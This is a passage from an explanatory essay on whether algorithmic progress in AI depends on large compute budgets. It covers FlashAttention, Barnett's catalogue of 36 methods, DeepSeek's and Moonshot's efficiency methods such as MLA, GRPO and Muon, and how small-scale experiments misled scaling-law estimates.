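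Companies became more involved as the work continued. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), a single-author paper, roughly doubled the speed. That version used only 35% of the capacity of the newer H100 chip, so *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi et al., 2024) redesigned it for that chip and made it 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The *FlashAttention-3* team included people from Nvidia, Meta, Together AI and two universities.

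Nvidia's next generation of chips required another redesign of FlashAttention. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), from a similar mix of companies and universities, reached up to 1.3 times the speed of Nvidia's own software on the B200 with *FlashAttention-4*. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, then made it the basis of one of their tools, as they explain in *FlexAttention FlashAttention-4 Fast and Flexible*. By September 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), from Meta and the firm Colfax Research, had gained another 7.3% on average across a set of benchmarks, as they report in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*.

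A university group therefore had the original insight, and people with early access to new chips did much of the later work. The authors released the code for versions 1, 3 and 4, so the richest labs could soon use the university group's discovery too.

### Barnett's 36 innovations

Two famous cases aren't enough to establish what is typical. Barnett's catalogue covers a wider range of methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of the two models. He chose methods that developers had used, rather than the most cited ones.

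For each method, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He separately recorded the hardware's peak capacity in TFLOP/s, or trillions of FLOP per second. When a paper gave too little detail, he sometimes got the figures from its authors.

Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible number of FLOP. For the rest, the number of FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth.

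The published experiments behind all 36 methods together used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the compute of Beam's main training phase. The method that used the most compute, a 2024 technique for training a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP. Even the hypothetical lab with 10²⁵ FLOP for experiments could repeat all of them with about 15% of that compute.

Barnett then asked how many of these methods researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would capping hardware at the equivalent of eight H100s. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

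The figure of about half hides a change over time. GPT-2's training took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and sorting Barnett's table by date gives this result:

| Year of method | Methods | Below GPT-2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 21 |

A cap at this level would have blocked few of the older methods and all of those from 2024. The change may be less sharp than it looks, because five of the eight methods from 2024 came from DeepSeek, which could test new methods in the models it was developing. Ideas published elsewhere that year that needed little compute may have come too late to be used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3.

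Only seven of the 36 methods came from universities, but they include FlashAttention, byte-pair encoding (a way to split text into tokens) and the optimizer AdamW. Both models use the last two. University research can also use many chips. One of the seven, a way to spread long texts across many processors, used hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s.

### ZeRO and the need for a cluster

A method can use almost no FLOP and still be out of reach for a small team. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft, addresses a problem that arises only when training a model on many GPUs at once. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU processes different text but holds a full copy of everything needed for training. That takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for the latest correction to it, and 12 for records the optimizer keeps. A model with 7.5 billion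 parameters therefore needs 120 gigabytes on every GPU, and GPUs at the time had at most 32.

ZeRO removes the duplicates. Each GPU stores only a share of the data and gets the rest from the others when it needs it. When everything is split across 64 GPUs, each one holds less than 2 of the 120 gigabytes, but communication between chips increases by about 50%.

Like FlashAttention, ZeRO leaves the mathematics of training unchanged, so a few training steps are enough to test it, but those steps have to run on a cluster. Rajbhandari and colleagues used 400 V100 GPUs for a version that split most of the data, but not the parameters, among them. It trained models of 100 billion parameters about ten times as fast as earlier systems could. They also found that doubling the number of GPUs, within the range of 64 to 400, more than doubled the speed, which they could not have learned from eight GPUs.

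Barnett lists ZeRO as using negligible total FLOP but needing hardware capable of 50,000 TFLOP/s, or roughly 50 H100s. A cap on total operations would not have blocked it, but the cap of eight H100s would have. The method with the largest hardware figure in his table, equivalent to about 480 H100s, also used negligible FLOP.

Thirteen of the 36 methods, like ZeRO and FlashAttention, do the same calculation more efficiently. Researchers therefore don't need to spend much compute testing whether these methods make the model worse, but at least eight of the 13 still exceeded the cap of eight H100s. FlashAttention is unusual in needing neither a long training run nor a large cluster.

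Renting lowers the barrier for teams that need a cluster but don't own one. At $2 per chip-hour, 400 GPUs cost $19,200 a day. But developing software for a cluster often takes months of running the software, finding a fault and running it again, and a company that owns the chips can do this whenever they are idle.

### What the published totals miss

The largest gap in Barnett's data is failed experiments. He counts only what appears in the final paper, so he calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Discovery therefore looks as if it took less compute than it did, and correcting this would help the case for rich labs. In the retest by Zhao and colleagues, two of 19 changes to the Transformer beat the baseline. If failures raised the compute behind every success in Barnett's catalogue tenfold, the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than the smaller invented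 lab's whole compute budget, but only 15% of the larger one's.

However, some of the compute Barnett counts may have been unnecessary, so, as he points out, his figures are not a lower bound on what a method requires. A team under a compute cap could have trained smaller models, stopped sooner or run its hardware for longer. This favours Sutskever's side. In the Transformer paper, for example, the base model alone beat all earlier results on English-to-German translation with a seventh of the big model's computation.

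The study also omits most later validation, and including it would favour rich labs. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model generates text. Researchers tested it mostly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. A count based on the first paper would include those small tests but leave out the later evidence that persuaded labs to use it, which took more compute. A small lab can use that evidence if someone publishes it, but otherwise has to run its own experiments.

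Barnett could not find the hardware capacity for 13 of the 36 methods, and 12 of those were large experiments that used at least 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than GPT-2. If all 12 had used more than eight H100s, the hardware cap would have ruled out about 60% of the catalogue. This is an upper estimate, because some could have run on eight H100s given enough time, but it shifts the result in favour of rich labs.

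Closed models are missing altogether because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish most of their methods. Barnett notes that these companies often work at the largest scales. Their unpublished methods may have needed much more compute, in which case leaving them out makes the small-experiment view look stronger than it should. But they may also include tricks that need little compute, which the companies keep secret because anyone could copy them, so it is harder to tell which view this omission favors.

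So is the omission of reinforcement learning and other training that follows pretraining. Barnett thought in 2025 that these stages generally used much less compute, which might make experiments cheaper and give small teams an advantage, but he added that this might not last. Later that year, Sutskever told Patel that, judging by online posts, labs were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If so, experiments on these stages may since have become expensive as well.

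The catalogue also gives every method equal weight, so losing half the methods might not halve progress. MIT FutureTech, a research group, reports in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the innovations it tested bring small gains, while a few whose benefit grows with scale account for most of the improvement. Whether this supports or weakens the case depends on how much compute those few took to develop. The Transformer was among the methods in the catalogue that took the least compute, while the Chinchilla scaling laws, a widely used guide to balancing model size against training data, took about 10²³ FLOP.

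Even with perfect data, the caps in Barnett's study would show only whether a team could have developed a method at all with a given amount of compute, not how labs with more compute compare to labs with less. Two labs may both have enough compute for a test that takes 10²¹ FLOP, but if one can run ten times as many of these tests, it may still find more methods, or find them sooner. The study is strong evidence that a lab doesn't need the most compute to make a useful discovery, but it provides little evidence about how much faster a lab with ten times the compute would go.

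### If the trend continues to 2028

Barnett extends his two trends to 2028. By then, the median new method would use about 10²⁴ FLOP (excluding methods that need almost no compute), and the median hardware capacity would be a million TFLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. He says caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

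At the prices used earlier for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, experiments totalling 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $2.25 million. Few university groups could afford that for one idea. The smaller hypothetical lab could develop ten such methods with its 10²⁵ FLOP, leaving no compute for ideas that fail, and the larger lab could develop a hundred. If the trend holds, a clever team with eight GPUs will find it much harder to repeat what the FlashAttention group did, unless its method is as easy to check as FlashAttention was.

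The extrapolation may even be too slow. The eight methods from 2024 used a median of about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and if that median grew 2.53-fold a year, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP during 2026. But eight methods are a small sample, and a lab that tests an idea inside a model it is building anyway may use far more compute than the idea needs.

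## DeepSeek and Moonshot: new methods from companies short of chips

Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), provide the best test of the scarcity argument. They have far less compute than the leading American labs but much more than a university group, and they publish detailed accounts of their methods. DeepSeek developed five of the eight methods from 2024 in Barnett's catalogue.

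### Multi-head latent attention

When a model generates text, attention uses a key and a value from every earlier token. The key shows how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information to pass on. Software keeps the keys and values in memory so it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text and can fill a GPU's memory.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 61 layers. Each layer has 128 attention heads, which run in parallel, and each head uses a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Standard attention would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

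Multi-head latent attention, or MLA, stores a compressed summary instead. A learned matrix W turns the layer's representation of the token, h, into 512 numbers, c = Wh. When the model computes attention, other learned matrices rebuild the keys and values for all 128 heads from c. Another 64 numbers, which all the heads share, encode the token's position, so the cache holds 576 numbers per token in each layer.

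With two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would need this much memory in a model of V3's shape:

| Type of attention | Numbers per token per layer | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 128 heads | 32,768 | 512 GB |
| Grouped, 8 sets of keys and values | 2,048 | 32 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 9 GB |

The 57-fold saving comes from a comparison that favors MLA, because many developers had already moved from standard attention to grouped attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a later model, describes the version with eight sets as a common choice. MLA's saving over that version is 3.6-fold.

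The saving comes mostly when the model is answering users, because a smaller cache lets each chip handle more or longer conversations. A company short of chips can then keep more of them for research. But MLA changes the model, so DeepSeek couldn't check it in a few training steps, the way a lab can check FlashAttention. DeepSeek first used MLA in DeepSeek-V2, a 236-billion-parameter model.

### Many small experts

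Like Beam, V3 is a mixture of experts. In most layers, a router sends each token to eight of 256 experts, and a shared expert processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of six, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much.

Google and others had already built mixtures of experts, but DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, which gives the router more combinations to choose from. In V3, the router picks eight of a layer's 256 experts for each token. That allows about 410 trillion combinations, although V3 rules some of them out to limit traffic between servers. If the layer instead had 64 experts, each four times as large, and used two per token, the computation would be the same, but the router could choose from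 only 2,016 pairs.

Developers usually spread work evenly across experts by adding a penalty to the training objective for uneven routing, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only whether the router picks it. After every training step, the software lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised the bias of underloaded ones by the same amount. DeepSeek turned these adjustments off for the last 500 billion tokens, while Beam's adjustments faded out gradually.

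DeepSeek tested this balancing method on a pair of models at each of two sizes, 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion total parameters. In the larger pair, the score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 70.7 to 74.5 and the score on a programming test rose from 40.2 to 46.3, while the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 68.3 to 67.2. DeepSeek ran similar pairs to test multi-token prediction. By the rule of six, these eight runs used about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 11% of the computation in V3's pretraining and more than most university groups could have obtained.

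### GRPO and the missing value model

DeepSeek's best-known contribution to reinforcement learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. During training, a model might answer a mathematics question and receive a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer to an easy question deserves less credit than a right answer to a hard one, so training compares each reward with a baseline, an estimate of how well the model would normally do on that question.

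The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline. This value model is often as large as the model being trained, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). Training without ZeRO's savings needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a value model with 7 billion parameters takes up 112 gigabytes.

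Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, got rid of it. With GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The credit for answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight answers are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a credit of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

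GRPO saves memory but can require generating more text. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often generate far more answers per question with GRPO than with PPO, because GRPO assigns credit to each answer only by comparing it with the others.

Shao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% before reinforcement learning to 51.7% after. That increase doesn't show how much GRPO gains over PPO.

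Better data contributed more in the same project. The team compared its collection of mathematical web pages with three public ones by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each, at about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per run. It then trained the 7-billion-parameter model largely on the collection that performed best. Before any reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on worked solutions, that model scored 36.2% on MATH, compared with 33.6% for Google's 540-billion-parameter Minerva.

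### What V3's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported that V3's full training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

The report states in the same passage that this covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research or ablations on architecture, algorithms and data. The eight ablation runs alone would add about $0.6 million at V3's cost per FLOP. The 5,000 hours of post-training also look too few to include training the DeepSeek R1-series model whose reasoning the team distilled into V3.

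DeepSeek has not published its research budget, but final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If V3's $5.6 million final run was a similar share of the spending behind it, DeepSeek spent a total of between $25 million and $58 million. That is still about a hundredth of what OpenAI spent in 2024, so DeepSeek was economical, but comparing $5.6 million with OpenAI's whole budget exaggerates the difference.

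DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, of which V3's pretraining would account for about four-fifths. Epoch's speculative figure for OpenAI's o1 is ten times higher. But Ho thinks many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

The V3 team trained on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, where the whole job would take 57 days, or only 16% of the cluster's time over a year. At the speed of V3's pretraining, the same cluster could repeat all the published experiments in Barnett's catalogue in about 25 days.

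DeepSeek's total stock is probably larger than this one cluster. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article by Tencent's technology news desk, estimates that DeepSeek and Moonshot each have thousands of chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. It says neither company is likely to have many GB200 NVL72 systems, which link 72 newer chips into one machine. These are the writer's inferences, and "thousands" could mean 3,000 or 9,000.

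### Muon: from a speed contest to a trillion parameters

Moonshot's best-known method, an optimizer (the rule for updating a model's parameters) called Muon, began outside the company. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, started a public contest called the modded-nanogpt speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. In 2024 he and six colleagues described Muon in a post on his website.

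Most large models, including V3, used AdamW, which sets the size of the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjusts the whole change at once. Any such change combines independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and a few strong directions often dominate. If one direction has strength 10 and another 0.1, an ordinary step moves the model 100 times as far in the first as in the second. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal to 1, so the model also learns from the weak directions.

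Calculating the directions exactly would be slow. Muon gets close by multiplying the matrix by itself in a particular pattern, several times over, after scaling it so that no strength exceeds 1. Each round changes a strength s to

as + bs³ + cs⁵,

where a, b and c are fixed numbers. With the values DeepSeek uses for the last two rounds in V4 (2, −1.5 and 0.5), a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one round and 0.999 after two. Eight earlier rounds use other values that raise small strengths faster.

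It was unclear whether Muon, which came from a speed contest, would work in a large model. In a 2025 paper, *Muon is scalable for LLM training*, Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and a rescaling of each update. After Muon evens out the strengths, the typical entry in an update is smaller in a larger matrix, about 0.022 if the longer side is 2,048 and 0.012 if it is 7,168. The rescaling cancels this difference and brings updates to the usual size, so a team can keep the training settings it has already tuned for AdamW.

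Moonshot had another problem while developing Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion parameters. In a mid-sized trial with Muon, attention scores quickly passed 1,000, according to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's report. Because softmax is exponential, a token that scores 10 points above another gets about 22,000 times its weight. When scores are in the hundreds, a small change in the parameters can shift all of a head's attention from one token to another, and training can become unstable. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) says that capping the scores was not enough, because the query-key dot products grew too large before the cap took effect.

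Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, rescales the parameters that produce the scores. After each update, it finds the highest score S in every attention head. If S exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √(τ/S). Each score is a product of a query and a key, so it is multiplied by τ/S. K2 used a threshold of 100, so a head whose highest score reached 400 would have both matrices halved, which would bring that score back to 100.

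During K2's first 70,000 training steps, 12.7% of the heads needed this correction at least once. After that, all stayed below the threshold without it. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike (a sudden jump in prediction error).

Muon was discovered in far smaller runs than the one that validated it. A ten-minute run on eight H100s at half their peak speed takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴, over a million times as much. Someone with one machine could find Muon, but the exploding scores appeared only in larger runs, and a small lab would have had no reason to look for them. Moonshot wanted the model anyway, so K2's pretraining was only partly a test, but the company risked a run worth about $5 million at V3's cost per FLOP.

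Other developers could then use the method without taking the same risk. DeepSeek moved most of V4's parameters from AdamW to Muon and adopted both of Moonshot's additions. It didn't need QK-Clip, because V4 normalises queries and keys before comparing them, which also stops the scores from exploding. *Motif 3* (2026) did use QK-Clip. Small-scale work on Muon has also continued. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) cites an April 2026 speedrun entry that applies Muon to attention heads in pairs. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, used a version that applies it to each head separately.

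### The newest models

By late 2026 both companies were training much larger models. The FLOP figures in this table come from applying the rule of six to pretraining.

| Model | First released | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
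| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

V4 keeps the mixture of experts and GRPO but replaces MLA with two new kinds of attention. One merges the cache entries for every few tokens into a single entry, then uses only the most relevant of these. The other merges many more tokens at a time and uses all the merged entries. On a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed.

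Another of V4's changes has a history much like Muon's. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a signal that runs through the whole model. Other researchers had proposed hyper-connections, which carry several copies of the signal and mix them between layers. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If mixing enlarged the signal by 10% at each layer, the signal would grow 335-fold over 61 layers. DeepSeek required the mixing weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1 in every row and column, so mixing cannot amplify the signal.

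K3 builds on DeepSeek's work by using a form of MLA in a quarter of its attention layers. The rest use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running, gradually fading summary of the text instead of an entry for every token. An earlier version ran slowly because some of its calculations divided by the fading factor, which could produce numbers too large for the GPU's fastest arithmetic. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot fixed this by limiting how fast the summary can fade. The divisor now stays above e⁻⁸⁰ over a block of 16 tokens, which keeps the results small enough for the whole calculation to use the chip's fast matrix units.

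Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that these and other changes, including better data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, which came out a year earlier. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year across the field, so Moonshot roughly kept pace. In the two-lab model, a lab with a tenth of its rival's research compute improves only 1.48-fold a year. Moonshot's figure is self-reported and includes gains from methods it learned from others, but it suggests that the two-lab model overstates the importance of compute, or that spillovers account for much of the difference.

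In September, DeepSeek followed V4 with V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and another new architecture. The company said the model beat K3 on several benchmarks and Anthropic's Opus 5 on some, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported that an October update completed tasks faster and with shorter outputs.

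Neither company had claimed to lead overall. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, and Moonshot said K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Did scarcity produce the ideas?

In a company statement published by 华尔街见闻 as *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot says its computing power for K3 was "not abundant". DeepSeek's methods also fit a shortage of chips. MLA and GRPO reduce memory use, the mixture of experts reduces arithmetic, and V3's limit on how many servers each token can be sent to reduces traffic between chips. Reducing that traffic matters more on the H800, because Nvidia had slowed its chip-to-chip links to comply with American export rules.

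But rich labs want the same savings and might keep their solutions secret, so published methods can't show whether DeepSeek was the first to find them or only the first to publish. Many of the ideas that DeepSeek and Moonshot built on also came from elsewhere. Muon grew out of a contest, mixtures of experts were an established design, and GRPO is a modification of PPO, which OpenAI developed. Scarcity may explain why the two companies took up these ideas and worked hard to make them usable, but it's a weaker explanation of where the ideas came from. Talent is another possible explanation. Ho cites MLA and GRPO as examples of great research taste, which doesn't depend on how many chips a lab has.

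There is stronger evidence that these companies were only relatively short of compute. In 2024 DeepSeek could test a method on a model with 228.7 billion parameters before using it in V3. Moonshot must have had substantial compute by 2026. If K3 trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, its pretraining took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would occupy 5,000 H800s for about 140 days at V3's training speed. Both companies had enough compute for the mid-sized runs that expose problems such as exploding attention scores. A lab with eight GPUs could not do those runs, so its ideas would reach a large model only if someone else tested them.

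DeepSeek is no longer short of money, either. It has raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15 billion at seven yuan to the dollar, in a funding round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. Export controls may still keep it from spending the money on the best chips. If scarcity were the main source of DeepSeek's ideas, it should produce fewer of them as its compute grows. So far that hasn't happened. V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as V3 and introduced at least as many new methods.

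## Do gains seen in small experiments hold at large scale?

Small experiments are the only research that nearly every lab can afford. If their results carry over to large models, a lab with few chips can discover methods about as well as a lab with many. If they don't, the lab with few chips will sometimes reject methods that would have worked in large models and adopt ones that won't, however good its researchers are.

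### Gains that grow and gains that stay constant

For some methods, the compute-equivalent gain f(C) is about the same at every amount of training compute C. If such a method halves the compute needed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it also roughly halves it at 10²⁵ FLOP, so one small test is enough to measure the gain.

A scale-dependent innovation is a method whose gain changes with the size of the training run. The usual example is the Transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward.

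The difference comes from the slope of the scaling curve. In the curve L = aCᵇ + c from Reflection's ladder, the exponent b sets how fast loss falls as compute grows. If an old method has exponent b₁, a new one has b₂, and both approach the same floor c, the gain is

f(C) = k × C^(1 − b₁/b₂),

where k is a constant. With equal exponents, the power of C is zero and the gain never changes. For the LSTM and the Transformer, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found exponents of −0.067 and −0.093, so the gain grows as C^0.28 and roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The same study compared a modern Transformer with a "retro" one that lacked several improvements made after 2017, and found exponents of −0.093 and −0.089, which are almost the same.

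Putting the published fits into the formula gives these approximate gains:

| Change | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 7 | 26 | 94 | 340 |
| Retro to modern Transformer | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The figures from 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards are extrapolations. In the study, using the Adam optimizer instead of the older SGD changed the exponent very little, so Adam's gain over SGD looks constant across scales.

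### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible.

The first experiments were ablations on a small Transformer. Each one changed the activation function, position encoding, normalization, learning-rate schedule or optimizer, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, they cut it by less than a factor of ten, and the total gain was little more than a third of what multiplying the separate gains would predict. With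 other methods from the literature added, the total was still below 100-fold.

The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77 times.

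At 2023 budgets, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the extrapolated gains are much larger:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

Only the first two depend on scale. Because gains multiply, the paper measures shares using logarithms, and by that measure these two account for 88% of the total. This reconstruction is still lower than the earlier estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, a difference that might come from better data, better tokenizers or errors in the exponents.

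For tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the same decade of better methods may have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips that Moore's law would give over ten years.

But these experiments were very small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. By the rule of six, the largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times as large.

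An extrapolation that long is very sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they kept the curve's other coefficient fixed instead. They report that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain throughout. I would trust that ranking much more than the figure of 3,360, but its stability under different exponents is a poor reason to trust it at 10²⁵ FLOP, where nobody has trained an LSTM.

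Better settings might also narrow the LSTM's gap with the Transformer, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published little on scaling LSTMs. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, whose estimate the study set out to explain, criticised an earlier version for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. He also noted that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods.

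The study counts mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, which may understate how much their benefit depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

### Multi-query attention

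A method can even make training less efficient in a small model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. One was multi-query attention, which makes the KV cache much smaller by having all the attention heads share one set of keys and values. Its compute-equivalent gain was 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger one, where a gain below 1 means that the method wastes training compute. A lab that looked only at the smaller model's loss would have dropped it.

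However, multi-query attention was meant to speed up text generation, and the 2019 paper that introduced it had already measured the speedup. In a small translation model, it cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a 12-fold improvement, with almost no change in translation quality. The small experiment showed the benefit, but few people needed it until models grew larger and conversations grew longer. Anyone could have calculated the future memory saving by hand, as with the cache sizes for DeepSeek-V3.

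The training results are also weak evidence of a trend, because they cover only two model sizes and some of the numbers conflict. In the larger model, multi-query attention reached a slightly lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain above 1, but the reported gain is 0.93. The methods that Sanderson and colleagues classify as independent of compute also gave smaller gains in the larger model. Three of them together gave a 3.5-fold gain at 50 million parameters and a 1.8-fold gain at 110 million.

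### How small experiments misled OpenAI

Even a lab with plenty of chips can draw the wrong conclusion from small experiments. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used small models to work out how to divide a training budget between model size and data. They concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of 0.5 and used their rule to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

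For a training budget of 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters, trained on about 75 billion tokens. The usual version of the Chinchilla rule, 20 tokens per parameter, gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens. Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

The mistake did little harm at the sizes OpenAI had tested. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule, assuming that rule is correct. The gain is a factor of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.4 at 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the correction took years partly because the mistake mattered little in small runs, and partly because the large runs that revealed it were expensive.

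Later work traced the error to details that matter mostly in small models. Kaplan's team did not count embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. Under the formula in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024), a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has 4.7 million embedding parameters, or 83% of the total. With 1 billion non-embedding parameters, the share is under 5%. Leaving embeddings out therefore distorts the trend in small models.

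Pearce and Song then trained five models with between 0.8 million and 4.6 million parameters. Even models this small could produce either rule, depending on whether the researchers counted the embedding parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with them and 0.74 without them.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found further causes. Their copy of Kaplan's set-up gave an exponent of 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting it to 0.73. Counting the computation in the model's last layer reduced their exponent to 0.71. Kaplan's team had also raised the learning rate slowly over the first 1.6 billion tokens, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total. Shortening this warm-up reduced the exponent to 0.60, and tuning the optimizer for each model size reduced it to 0.50. A different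 part of the learning-rate schedule, which the DeepMind team had blamed, had little effect.

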